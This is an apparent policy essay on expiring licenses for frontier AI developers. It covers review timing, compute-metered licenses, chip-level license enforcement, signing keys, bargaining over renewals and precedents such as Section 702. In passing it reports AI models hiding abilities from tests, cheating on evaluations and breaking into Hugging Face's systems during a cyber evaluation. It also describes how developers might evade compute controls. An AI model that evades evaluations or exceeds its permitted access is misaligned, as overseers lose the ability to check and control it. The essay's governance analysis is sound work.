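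Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, raises a more basic objection by comparing estimates based on METR's chart with figures that OpenAI and Google released about real work inside the companies. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal time horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend predicts. If the doubling time on real work were twice METR's, an eight-month wait would bring a 2.2-fold rise instead of a 4.7-fold one, and an annual license would look less reckless. The abilities that worry regulators may also grow at a different rate from programming skill. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found the recent acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, so the finding is weak evidence about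 skill at deceiving an evaluator.

A fast takeoff would have the opposite effect, because the doubling time would keep shrinking. Suppose the next doubling takes 3.6 months and each later one takes 20% less time than the one before. Eight months would then allow a roughly sixfold rise, not very different from the rise at a steady rate. But fourteen months would allow a rise of more than a hundredfold, compared with 15-fold at a steady rate. The monthly license would work well at first but eventually fail too. Once doublings took a week, the average wait of 22 days would allow a ninefold rise.

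Some evidence suggests that progress is already speeding up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on Anthropic's internal data, though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR also saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but regretted that Anthropic had redacted the analysis behind this conclusion.

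After reading the assessment, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) brought their forecasts forward in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They now expect that, without a deliberate slowdown, a company will at some point in 2027 be able to do better research with AI alone than with the best human researchers and no AI. If they are right, a twelve-month license granted in January 2027 could still be in force when that happens.

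### Reviews that miss the danger

So far we have assumed that every review catches any danger visible by the cut-off. If each review instead catches it with probability q, catching it takes 1/q reviews on average. An average of 1/q − 1 reviews therefore fail, and each failure adds another full term T to the wait. The average wait becomes T/2 + L + T(1 − q)/q.

If reviews catch half of all dangers, q is 0.5 and the extra wait is exactly one term. The average delay is then 20 months with the annual license and 52 days with the monthly one. The break-even term also falls, from 152 days to about 51 for the commission with a 90-day deliberation delay and a 14-day cut-off.

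Frequent reviews shorten the delay when a review misses a danger, because the next one comes in a month instead of a year. But an authority that has to review everything monthly will probably do it less carefully. If a monthly review catches three dangers in ten, the average wait is 92 days, about the same as with the slow commission. If it catches only one in ten, the wait is 292 days, and nearly all the benefit of the shorter term is gone, since an annual review that catches eight in ten takes 11 months. Reviewers may also have reasons to approve that are unrelated to workload, which would lower q at any term.

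The formula also overstates the value of repeated reviews because it treats them as independent. If a model can hide an ability from a particular test, it can probably hide it from the same test next month. Twelve monthly reviews that miss the same ability are then worth little more than one, so an authority would do better to change its tests between renewals than to add renewals.

A different reading of the evidence about a model can come months later, as it did for Anthropic's models from July 2026. Anthropic's risk report in August covered the danger that AI would automate AI research. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risks from the July 15 models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. The review appeared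 113 days after July 15, slightly more than one doubling of the time horizon. A reviewer deciding whether to renew a license in September would have had Anthropic's view but not METR's. A reviewer with all the evidence might still have renewed, because METR considered it only plausible that the models had crossed the threshold.

### How many reviews short terms need

With five frontier developers, annual licenses require five reviews a year and 30-day licenses require about sixty. METR's assessment of Anthropic gives an idea of how much work a thorough review takes. Bot Mutiny reports that it occupied the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff from August 12 to October 29, or roughly 28 person-weeks, and included about fifteen interviews. Repeating that work every 30 days would take six or seven full-time people per developer, or about 33 for all five, which a government could easily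 pay for.

Calendar time is the harder constraint, because eleven weeks do not fit into thirty days. Either several teams would have to work on overlapping reviews of the same company, or one large team would have to work much faster. Some steps are hard to shorten. METR says that a single time-horizon evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks, although the test runs themselves should need only about a day. The remaining time is spent setting up the model, restarting failed runs and checking whether the model cheated. A seven-day cut-off therefore allows only the minimum time for one kind of test, and none for commissioners to read the results. A 21-day cut-off would allow more time, but it would raise the average wait under a 30-day license from 22 days to 36, still well below the slow commission's 90.

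METR can also skip models when it is busy. In May 2026 it listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among recent models that had no time-horizon measurement. A licensing authority with the same backlog would have to renew a license without the test or let it lapse. To keep up, the authority could limit each monthly review to what had changed since the last renewal and do a full assessment once a year. The monthly reviews would then have a lower q, but the full assessment might catch what they missed.

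Staggering the renewal dates spreads out the review work, but it delays the point at which all developers have stopped. Suppose researchers discover a danger common to all five developers' models, and each developer holds an annual license with its own random expiry date. The average wait for any one developer is still 8 months, but the last of the five continues for 12 months on average. A shared expiry date would avoid this extra delay, but it would put every review into the same few weeks and give investors in every laboratory the same deadline.

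### Metering by computation instead of time

A license could also expire after a set number of operations. If the allowance is K operations and the developer uses R per second, the term is K/R seconds. An allowance of 10^27 operations lasts about 116 days on a cluster that performs 10^20 operations per second. If the developer doubles the size of the cluster, the allowance lasts 58 days, and the authority gets its review in half the time even if it doesn't notice the expansion. This would help the rule keep pace with AI. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, report that the computation used in the largest training runs has grown more than fourfold a year over the last decade. They also list secure meters, tamper-resistant counters and clocks among the components that chips might need to enforce such limits.

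The evidence cut-off is harder to set, however, because the allowance is measured in operations and a review takes a certain number of days. If the authority starts a 14-day review when 14 days of computation remain at the current rate, and the developer then doubles its use, the license expires after seven days with the review half done. The authority would have to limit how fast a developer could use the last part of the allowance, or start the review early enough to finish even at the fastest possible use.

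The larger weakness is that AI can improve without using more computation. If a new training method gets the same result with half the operations, a developer can make twice as much progress before the license expires. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, acknowledge that better algorithms would soon make any fixed computation threshold outdated. They suggest lowering the threshold when a model reaches a given level of performance with less computation than earlier ones needed. The same approach could shrink the allowance in each new license, but only after someone had measured the improvement. By then, the developer might have used most of its existing allowance.

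*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's researchers were confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain Anthropic's recent acceleration. A metered license would have kept getting shorter as the company's use grew, but it would not have accounted for monthly progress roughly doubling.

A license metered only in operations could let most of a takeoff happen within one allowance if AI research can keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, describes this acceleration as a loop: better models supply more research labor, the labor adds to the total research effort, and the effort produces better models. The loop could stall at the second step if researchers had plenty of ideas but too few chips to test them on. Davidson argues that METR's finding rules out the strongest version of this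 view, since labor has already roughly doubled the speed of progress without running into such a limit. But a shortage of chips could still slow progress later, and some new algorithms may show their advantage only in larger training runs. In that case developers would have to use more computation to keep improving, and the meter would work better than it does now.

A license that expires after a set amount of computation would overlook AI agents that do research if it counted only large training runs, because these agents use computation when they write code and run experiments. A license that expires on a fixed date avoids such measurement problems but doesn't account for a sudden expansion in computing. Ending the license on a fixed date or after a fixed number of operations, whichever comes first, addresses both problems but makes the expiry date harder to predict.

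### When an emergency power is still needed

Under a default-off rule, stopping work means waiting for the license to expire instead of waiting for agreement to stop. With an annual license, waiting for expiry can easily take longer. An authority would therefore still need the power to stop work mid-term whenever a danger could cause damage in less than T + L. It would need that power for any danger discovered just after a cut-off, however short the license.

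When a commission can order a stop and the license also expires, the work stops at whichever comes first. If the commission takes 90 days to agree and has a 14-day cut-off, adding an annual license reduces the average wait only to about 82 days, because the license ends the work first in only about a fifth of cases. Adding a 60-day license reduces the average to 44 days. Both figures assume that the commission works just as hard to reach agreement as it would without the license, but members who know that a renewal is coming may prefer to wait for it.

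The emergency power is of little use if it needs the same majority as an ordinary order, because the deadlocked four-member commission would struggle to find three votes for either. A statute could give the power to a single official, or let two of the four members suspend a license until its next renewal. Both options would produce more unwarranted suspensions, though a short license term would limit how long each one lasted.

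The order should also last until the license comes up for a renewal that can take the new evidence into account. A provisional order under the FRONTIER Act lasts up to 45 days. If developers held 30-day licenses with a 7-day cut-off, that renewal would come within 37 days, before the order ran out. One official could stop the work on the first day, and the two worried commissioners could then keep it stopped by refusing to renew. With a 12-month license and a 2-month cut-off, such a renewal would be at least two months away. Unless the Secretary issued a final order in time, the developer could resume work on day 46.

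## How the work would be stopped when a license lapses

In the timing model, the work ends when the license expires. In practice, that happens only if the license covers the dangerous activity and someone or something makes the developer stop.

### What the license covers

A frontier laboratory uses its chips to train new models and to run existing models for customers. It also runs models, sometimes unreleased ones, as agents that write code and carry out experiments for its own researchers. By June 2026, Anthropic's model Claude accounted for more than 80% of the company's code contributions, according to Quartz (2026).

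When a license covers only public release, its lapse ends customers' access to the model but not the laboratory's internal work. Suppose a laboratory's release license lapses on June 1 and the authority stays deadlocked until September. The laboratory takes its model off the market, but its AI agents keep working on the successor, now with the chips that used to serve customers. The lost revenue would eventually hurt the laboratory, but over one summer the lapse could speed up its research. By September it may have a stronger model than the one that caused the alarm. S. 5616, S. 2938 and China's interim measures cover only deployment, so all three would let internal work continue.

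A lapsed training license would stop a laboratory from training its next model, but its AI agents could still look for better training methods and prepare a run to start once the license is renewed. To prevent that, the license would also have to cover the use of AI for AI research, which is hard to distinguish from other uses. An agent debugging a bank's software puts much the same load on a chip as one debugging the laboratory's training code. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* acknowledges the general problem that a chip has no information about what people do with its results, so it cannot be used to determine whether someone looking for security flaws wants to repair or exploit them. Inspectors would have to read the laboratory's internal records, or the law would have to cap the computing that a laboratory may use for itself.

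| License required for | New training runs | AI agents doing the laboratory's research | Service to customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public release | Continue | Continue, possibly with more chips | Stops |
| Training | Stop | Continue | Continues |
| Training and AI research | Stop | Stop | Continues |
| All use of frontier models | Stop | Stop | Stops |

### A full stop or a freeze

The last two rows of the table are a freeze at the present level and a full stop. A full stop is easier to check than a freeze because any running model is a violation, but it does far more damage to people who have nothing to do with the dispute. McEachran (2026) warns in *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* that a shutdown could disrupt daily operations around the world and that organizations need a plan for one.

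A freeze lets customers keep using the current model, so it helps only if the danger lies in the next one. It would not withdraw a model already in service that turned out to help people make weapons. A statute could instead require the developer to return to the last model that passed a review. The AI Kill Switch Act has a similar provision, which directs the Secretary to consider requiring companies to be able to move dependent operations to a backup system or an earlier version. With this kind of fallback, the developer would have to keep the old model ready to run, and customers would have to check that their software still worked with it.

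OpenAI voluntarily halted some of its training in August 2026, after its models broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks* reports that the company paused reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) for two weeks on its latest models for deployment. It also kept its largest planned run on hold while smaller training runs and evaluations continued. So a laboratory can stop some kinds of training without stopping them all. But OpenAI chose the scope itself and could end the pause whenever it liked, so the episode provides little evidence about whether an outside authority could verify such a halt.

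### Saving the work

During training, developers regularly save checkpoints, which are copies of the model and the training state from which the run can resume. If a developer saves one every three hours, a sudden halt loses at most three hours of work. Checkpoints therefore greatly reduce the computation lost to a mistaken stop, though not necessarily its other harms.

But the half-trained model would still exist, so someone could steal it or resume the run elsewhere. Deleting it would remove that risk but also destroy evidence, and the AI Kill Switch Act would require a company under a shutdown order to preserve its model weights and operating records. As a possible compromise, the chips that *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes could encrypt the weights so that only approved chips could read them.

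Separate deadlines make sense when a license lapses, with hours to stop training and weeks to shut down services that people depend on. A hospital that relies on a model may take weeks to replace it, while any grace period for training adds directly to the waits in the timing model.

### Exemptions for safety work

Two of the commission's four members wanted better tests before doing anything. If the laboratory is not allowed to run the model at all after the license lapses, nobody can carry out those tests, and the commission may stay deadlocked permanently. A workable rule therefore has to let someone test the halted model.

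An exemption for testing carries its own risk. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during an internal cyber evaluation, and a blanket exemption would have covered that evaluation. The authority could instead attach conditions to the exemption, such as an isolated network, outside supervision and a limit on computation.

Safety research can also involve training. Researchers might teach a small model to deceive to see whether a test catches it. A cap on operations would allow such experiments while preventing a laboratory from relabeling its main training run as safety research. It would also block safety research that needs the largest models, so the authority would have to approve that research case by case.

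### Penalties

The simplest way to stop the work is to make further training illegal once the license lapses, with fines for a developer that continues or prison for its managers. Large companies with known addresses and investors wary of legal trouble will usually obey, as Anthropic did when the Commerce Department ordered it to restrict Claude Fable 5.

If a developer keeps working after its license lapses, however, an official has to act to stop it, and if no one does, the developer can continue. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, an ordinary violation can cost up to $2 million a day, but only after the Secretary gives notice, offers a hearing and determines that the company broke the law. If a licensing statute copied this procedure and left the determination to the commission, an unlicensed laboratory could keep training without a fine for as long as the commission was deadlocked. Legislators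 could avoid this by letting a prosecutor bring the case without the commission's approval and by making the fine accrue from the date the license expired.

Officials also need a way to detect work that continues after a license lapses. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reviewed the compute rules of the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom and found that all of them relied on figures reported by developers. Electricity use can reveal that a large cluster is running, but by itself it does not distinguish AI training from, say, a climate simulation. Monitoring it would be enough to enforce a full stop at a site used only for AI, but enforcing a freeze would require inspectors inside the building.

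### Refusal by data centers and cloud providers

Many developers rent their computing power, so the law could require the provider to check for a current license and close the account when the license expires, without instruction from the commission. Ansari rates this as possible today, since cloud companies already suspend accounts and restrict access to chips. The California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 contained an early version. According to the California Legislature's summary, the bill would have required operators of computing clusters to have written procedures for assessing customers who used enough computing power to train a covered model, with civil penalties for violations.

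A provider may be able to notice a training run without reading the customer's code. Ansari reports that classifiers using signals such as power consumption and network traffic have identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model architectures. But if one job in a hundred were training, and the classifier were equally accurate on training and other jobs, about five alarms in six would be false. Nobody has systematically tested the method against customers who try to disguise their work.

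The larger gap is computing that the developer owns. Google trains models in its own data centers, so it would have to refuse service to itself. Developers that rent computing could split their work among several providers or move it abroad.

Officials can cut the power if they know where the work is being done. Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, told Hall in *What even is an AI kill switch?* that a local cut-off is probably technically trivial ("You literally unplug a cable"), but that doing the same worldwide would be almost impossible. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) points out that disconnecting a whole data center causes far more collateral damage than disconnecting one chip, and that other tenants may be using the same building.

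### Chips that need a fresh license

With offline licensing, the chip itself enforces the expiry. It needs no internet connection, because the license can arrive on a physical drive, as *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) explains. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, sets out a design that works as follows:

1. When the chip powers on, its allowance of computation is zero. It generates a random number, which its owner passes to the authority.
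2. If the authority approves, it uses a secret key to sign a license that is valid only for that number and grants a set amount of work.
3. The chip checks the signature against a public key in its circuitry. The public key can confirm a signature but cannot produce one. If the signature is valid, the chip adds the amount to its allowance.
4. Each operation reduces the allowance by one. At zero, the chip stops until it gets another license.

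The owner cannot use the same license twice because the chip requires a signature on a new random number each time. Petrie's numbers are 128 bits long, so the chance of an accidental repeat is negligible.

Some designs slow the chip down instead of stopping it. Ansari describes a RAND scheme in which an unlicensed chip runs at 1% of its normal performance. A cluster of 100,000 unlicensed chips would do roughly the work of 1,000 licensed ones. This might be enough for small tests, but a training run planned for three months would take about 25 years.

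*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024), an earlier proposal, would have enforced licenses through firmware, the built-in software that controls a chip. Each license named one chip, carried a serial number and allowed a set number of clock cycles, the ticks that pace a chip's work. The chip rejected any license whose serial number was not higher than the last one it had used. The sample license allowed 10^15 cycles, or just under six days on a chip running at two billion cycles a second. The design could be deployed quickly because a firmware update could reach chips that customers had already bought, but it was vulnerable to physical attacks on the hardware.

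The 2025 design puts thousands of separate security blocks on each chip. Each block checks its own license and controls a small but essential function, such as addition or routing data. An attacker would have to defeat most of the blocks without breaking the functions they control. Ten thousand blocks would occupy about 0.5% of the area of an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip.

Both of Petrie's designs switch the whole chip on or off, so a lapse would stop the chips from serving customers as well as from training models. The authority could keep licensing the chips in data centers that serve customers, but it would then have to trust the owners not to use those chips for training.

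*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes a more selective design that could enforce something closer to a freeze. A second processor, sealed in a tamper-proof case with the AI chip, monitors what goes in and out and can require a license only for large training runs. Without a license, the chip follows baseline rules that always allow some work. This could include anything on a cluster too small to be dangerous, and particular models that the authorities have signed as safe. Most chips that serve customers might then never need a license.

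This arrangement limits the authorities' power over chip owners, but it also means they could not withdraw their approval of a signed model, even if its dangers became clear only years later, or reliably fix mistakes in the baseline rules. An approved model could also keep doing AI research for its developer unless the rules somehow prevented it.

### Why the chip does not wait for an "off" signal

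With a remote off-switch, the authority would send a signal only when it wanted a chip to stop, but an owner who wanted to keep training could block that signal by disconnecting the chip from the network. Petrie adds that a chip may be shielded, offline and in an unknown place. Isolating a chip with an expiring license would not keep it running, because it would use up its allowance and stop. Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, suggested to Hall a version in which each chip would need a message from the authorities every minute.

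This reasoning does not involve deadlocked commissions, but it leads to the same default. Other hardware controls use the opposite default. Lacsina's *Nvidia builds hardware 'kill switch' to stop AI agents that go rogue* describes a product called Sentry that can quarantine an agent within milliseconds after it crosses a security boundary. Agents can work until Sentry catches them crossing a boundary, so it does not stop them when a license expires.

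Even with expiring chip licenses, work can continue by default if the computer that signs them keeps issuing new ones. Petrie's calculation for the random numbers assumes a million chips with a thousand blocks each and two licenses per block per day. That is two billion signatures a day, or about 23,000 a second, so the signing has to be automatic. If the computer signs until someone orders it to stop, a commission too divided to give that order can't stop the chips. The computer must instead check the expiry date of the developer's legal license before every signature and refuse to sign once that date has passed.

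The chips would still have some allowance left on that day. With six-day chip licenses, they could run for up to six more days, or three on average if their renewal times were spread evenly. Under the 2024 design, owners might also save up unused licenses. To discourage this, Petrie suggests that regulators demand proof that a chip has used its earlier licenses before issuing more.

### What exists today

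No AI chip on the market stops when a government license expires, though some of the necessary features exist. Nvidia's documentation for the H100 describes firmware checks and protection against reinstalling older firmware, two of the features that Petrie's 2024 design requires. Intel already sells processors with features that a customer must pay to unlock. According to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the kind of location checks at issue in the proposed Chip Security Act could not disable a chip.

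In 2024 Petrie estimated that a developer could build a firmware proof of concept in three months and that existing chips might support licensing within a year. Two years later, Ansari still classed hardware off-switches as technically plausible but lacking working prototypes. The sealed processor in the more selective design also lacks a working prototype, and its designers say that securing it physically to a very high standard could take several years.

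Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop the new chips, and that replacing enough of the existing chips would take four more years. If the companies started in December 2026, the system would be ready between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. That is at least four years after some forecasters expect AI working alone to do better research than the best human researchers working without AI.

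Older chips would not need licenses unless their owners installed new firmware. Suppose the world's AI computing capacity doubles every year and every new chip has the mechanism. After four years, the old chips would make up only a sixteenth of the total. But those still working could do everything they could at the start, and better training methods would let them do more. The authority would have to track them down or control them through penalties and inspections. Governments could require the firmware update, as Petrie suggests, or make it a condition of buying more chips.

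For the next few years, governments would rely mainly on the law and the cooperation of data centers to stop work when a license lapses. Chip licensing matters more later in the 2030s, or in a crisis severe enough that governments accept rushed firmware with known weaknesses.

### Outages

Any system that stops when no new license arrives will sometimes stop by accident. If the signing service fails, or the cable between it and a data center breaks, the chips use up their allowances and halt, even though nobody has found any danger. Petrie proposes making each license last for days, so that engineers have time to restore the connection or deliver new licenses by satellite link or on a storage device. Longer licenses also delay an intended stop, so the authority has to weigh a few more days of dangerous work against the harm from false stops.

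Power cuts would cause a different problem, because in the 2025 design the allowance returns to zero whenever a chip loses power. After a regional blackout, every block on every chip in the area would need a new license before it could do anything, and the requests would arrive at about the same time. Owners could not store spare licenses in advance, because each license works only for the random number that a block has generated. Unless the signing service had enough spare capacity to handle all the requests, chips would sit idle well after the power came back.

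### Who would hold the signing keys

*Resourced Authority* (2026) calls the signing key "the locus of governance authority". A law may authorize a commission to renew licenses, but in practice the chips accept renewals from whoever holds the key. Petrie argues in the 2024 paper that chipmakers should not decide who gets licenses, because they might fear bad publicity from refusing one. They could still deliver licenses that a regulator had approved. Even then, a chipmaker would keep considerable power because it signs the firmware. In the 2024 design, someone who stole the chipmaker's key could pass off altered firmware as genuine and bypass the licensing system.

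Splitting the authority's signing key among several holders guards against theft and enforces the voting rule. Each of the four commissioners could hold a share, with any three shares enough to sign. The commissioners could not sign 23,000 licenses a second themselves, so they could instead sign a monthly certificate that the signing computer needs in order to work. If they voted two to two, there would be no certificate, and the chips would stop working as their existing licenses ran out, without anyone having to enforce the lapse.

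The choice matters even more between countries. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* considers licenses that any one of several governments could sign, and others that would need signatures from a majority or all of them. If one signature is enough, each government can keep its own laboratories running without the others' agreement, but if all must sign, any government can halt everyone's work by refusing or failing to answer. Ansari lists signatories that don't respond as an unsolved problem and expects many states to reject a system that gives others such leverage over them.

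Someone who stole the authority's key could produce unlimited valid licenses and keep the chips running after a lapse, perhaps without the authority noticing. If every copy of the key were destroyed, the chips would shut down permanently once their allowances ran out. Backups protect against this loss but give thieves more copies to steal. Petrie recommends storing encrypted backups in several places, requiring several independent parties to cooperate to sign licenses, and using different keys for different batches of chips. Separate keys are particularly important in the 2025 design because the manufacturer builds the matching public key permanently into the circuit. After a theft, the authority could not change the public key in chips it had already approved for sale, and the affected batch would accept forged licenses until its owners replaced it.

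## Why renewals tend to be granted

Even if chips cannot run without a current license, expiry won't stop them if the authority always renews it. Worried commissioners may vote to renew a license they dislike if refusing would shut down services that millions of people use. This consideration was missing from the timing model, in which worried commissioners withhold their votes.

### How a harsh fall-back helps the developer

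In Romer and Rosenthal's model, people accept more when the fallback is worse. The model can be applied to AI by measuring permitted computation on a scale from 0, a full stop, to 100, everything the developer wants. An authority might prefer to permit 30 but be able only to accept or refuse the level the developer proposes.

If refusal means 0, the authority will accept up to 60, so the developer asks for 60. If refusal means a freeze at 20, the authority will accept at most 40.

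In general, an authority with an ideal of m and a fall-back of r, where r is below m, accepts up to 2m − r. If the fall-back is a freeze at or above m, the authority accepts no increase and the level stays at r. A freeze therefore leads to less computation than the threat of a full stop, unless the present level is already more than twice the authority's ideal. An authority with an ideal of 30 would accept up to 60 under threat of a full stop. A freeze at 50 is above its ideal but still below 60, while a freeze at 70 would be worse for it than accepting 60.

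Suppose the two worried members of the four-member commission would ideally permit 10 and 20 units of computation, the other two would ideally permit 50 and 60, and a renewal needs three votes. If refusal stops the work entirely, the member who prefers 20 will accept up to 40, so the developer gets 40. If refusal freezes the level at 20, both worried members reject any increase and the level stays at 20. The commission therefore permits twice as much computation when refusal would mean a full stop, because it agrees to a renewal and avoids the deadlock that would have halted the work.

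These figures assume that commissioners dislike too much and too little computation equally. If each point above 30 bothered the single authority twice as much as each point below it, its limits would fall from 60 and 40 to 45 and 35. But commissioners who expect the public to blame them for a shutdown would accept more than the model predicts. The model also covers only one vote, in which the developer knows exactly what the authority wants. An authority that faces the same developer every year might refuse a renewal once to make its later threats believable.

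The argument also depends on the authority being unable to make a counter-offer. If it can, it offers 30, and the developer accepts because it prefers 30 to either 0 or 20. The fall-back then makes no difference. Romer and Rosenthal reach a similar result for open competition, where rival proposals push the outcome toward what the median voter wants.

The power to amend a renewal application may be less useful than it appears, because the authority needs time and technical knowledge to write workable conditions. A developer that files a complicated application ten days before expiry leaves the authority little choice but to accept or reject it as written, even if the statute allows amendments. A statute could require early applications and let the authority grant a shorter term or a smaller allowance than the developer requested.

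Oregon's school budget votes provide a test of how much the fall-back matters. Before 1987, a school district whose voters rejected its levy often had to fall back on very low spending, or none. From 1987 to 1990, the fall-back was at least the previous year's spending in dollars. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal found in *The twilight of the setter?* that this change sharply limited officials' ability to win large budgets by threatening voters with the alternative. The closest equivalent for AI is a freeze instead of a full stop when a license expires, though a school board has no rival laboratories, and voters can judge a school more easily than a commissioner can judge a model.

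Romer and Rosenthal also warned about a sunset bill then before Congress, which would require federal programs to seek new authority at least every five years. They thought it might strengthen the agencies it was meant to discipline, particularly if overworked committees stopped scrutinizing programs that a majority would never allow to end. A frontier developer could gain the same kind of leverage without any change in the law. As more hospitals and banks come to depend on its models, regulators become less willing to consider a full stop, which makes the same license easier to renew.

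### The case that expiry improves decisions

Gersen is more optimistic, because lawmakers who must renew a policy have to look at it again, and by then they know more than when they adopted it. Gersen traces the argument to Alexander Hamilton's defense of the constitutional rule that Congress may fund the army for no more than two years at a time. Hamilton expected the rule to force a public vote on whether to keep an army and to give the opposition a regular chance to raise the alarm.

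Expiry also shifts bargaining power. When the First Congress debated a tariff law, Elbridge Gerry argued that without an end date, the president or a single chamber could block its repeal. An end date removes that blocking power, and an expiring license likewise removes it from the two commissioners who block a stop order.

Gersen thinks temporary laws are especially useful against newly recognized risks, when lawmakers know little and expect to learn more. Frontier AI fits that description. But Gersen concedes that renewal debates may be less thorough than the original ones, and Kysar (2011) denies that sunsets tend to give lawmakers better information. *The Pivotal Politics of Temporary Legislation* argues that renewal depends less on the temporary policy than on whether key legislators can accept the permanent policy that applies if it expires. This is close to Romer and Rosenthal's point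 about the fall-back.

Congress let a ten-year ban on certain assault weapons lapse in 2004, but in March 2006 it renewed most of the expiring parts of the USA PATRIOT Act, the main surveillance law passed after September 11.

### When the user of a power renews it

Reviews are weakest under the National Emergencies Act of 1976. A national emergency, which gives the president extra legal powers, ends after a year unless the president publishes a notice continuing it. Jimmy Carter declared one over Iran in November 1979, during the hostage crisis. By November 2025, presidents had continued it 46 times. Dozens of other emergencies were in force that year.

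Presidents do end some emergencies, as Barack Obama did in 2015 with one concerning Liberia. But the yearly deadline has not produced the public deliberation that Hamilton hoped for. The act also requires Congress to consider every six months whether to end each emergency, yet for more than forty years neither chamber voted on ending one. When both chambers voted in 2019 to end the emergency at the Mexican border, Donald Trump vetoed the resolution, the kind of veto Gerry had worried about in 1789.

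The president both uses the emergency powers and decides whether to renew them, so he or she doesn't have to persuade anyone else. The FRONTIER Act's yearly disclosure statement has a similar weakness, because the developer renews it. A sunset license needs a separate authority that can refuse renewal.

### When a separate authority renews it

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can license a US nuclear power reactor for up to 40 years and then renew the license for up to 20 years at a time. Since the first renewal in 2000, the NRC has renewed the licenses of about 90 reactors and refused none.

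The reviews can make plants safer even if none ends in a refusal. Owners who expect expensive repairs may close a plant instead of applying. Those who apply must show how they will manage the aging of pipes, cables and concrete, and the NRC can send an application back. In 2005 it returned the application for the Beaver Valley plant in Pennsylvania as inadequate, and the owner later submitted a new one.

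An unbroken run of approvals is informative only if we have some idea how many applications deserve refusal. If one AI renewal application in 20 did, a perfect reviewer would have about a 5% chance (0.95^60) of approving 60 in a row, so such a run would be a good reason to suspect the reviews. If only one in 100 did, the chance would be 55%. Five developers with annual licenses would take twelve years to accumulate 60 decisions. Monthly licenses would shorten that to one year, but successive reviews of the same model would not be independent, so the run would be weaker evidence.

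Expiry has been a greater threat to state agencies. Colorado passed the first general state sunset law in 1976, and by 1981 there were 36 such laws. Several states later repealed or suspended theirs, partly because the reviews cost a lot and closed few agencies. Texas kept its law, and since 1977 it has abolished about 40 agencies and merged about 50 more into other bodies. A legislature can therefore refuse renewal, especially when another agency can take over the work. A frontier laboratory has no such replacement unless its customers can switch to another model.

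The Texas law also shows that a deadline can give politicians leverage on matters unrelated to the expiring agency. In 2017 the lieutenant governor, Dan Patrick, held up the extension of several agencies, including the board that licenses doctors, to force a special session on other bills. One of those bills would have restricted which bathrooms transgender people could use. The governor called the session and the legislature extended the agencies, but the bathroom bill failed. The deadline shifted bargaining power, as Gersen predicts, but the dispute produced little information about the licensing of doctors.

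### Eighteen years of Section 702

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act is the most useful of these cases because it has both been renewed and lapsed. It let US intelligence agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad, including those with Americans, without a court order for each target. Congress enacted it in 2008 with an end date and renewed it in 2012, 2018 and 2024. Administrations of both parties wanted it to continue. The Biden administration pushed for renewal but opposed a general warrant requirement for searches about Americans, according to Brookings' *A key intelligence law expires in April*.

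The deadlines did force Congress to review the program. CyberScoop (2026) counts 56 changes in the 2024 law. Representative Jim Jordan, who had voted against that law, said in 2026 that its reforms had "made a huge difference" (Holland & Knight, 2026). This matches Gersen's argument, in which a renewal brings changes and lawmakers judge the results before the next one.

CyberScoop reports that supporters and critics still couldn't agree on what the numbers showed. *Ranking Member Himes One Page Fact Sheet on FISA Section 702* puts the FBI's compliance with the rules above 99% in both 2024 and 2025. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, points to a narrow warrant requirement that applied from 2018 through 2024. The FBI carried out dozens of searches that needed such a warrant and never obtained one. Congress had added this requirement at one renewal, and the FBI ignored it until the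 next. An AI authority that attaches conditions to a license would have to check compliance during the term as well as at the end.

Within each of these multi-year periods, the surveillance also needed yearly approval, which more closely resembles an AI license. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that officials had to submit their procedures to a special court, which could order corrections or approve the surveillance for up to a year. The court's power to demand changes sometimes helped, but it did not make refusal likely. The court found the FBI's search procedures deficient in 2018, and the government amended them the following year. In 2022, when the government reported more than 278,000 improper searches, the court described the FBI's compliance problems as "persistent and widespread" but still approved the program.

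Congress finally let the law lapse in 2026. In April, after conservative Republicans refused to reauthorize it unchanged, Congress extended it by ten days (The Washington Times, 2026). Congress then added six weeks, with the House voting 261 to 111 (Bloomberg Government, *Congress Approves Six-Week Patch of Controversial Spy Powers*, 2026). On June 11 the House left for recess without passing another short extension, and the law expired the next day.

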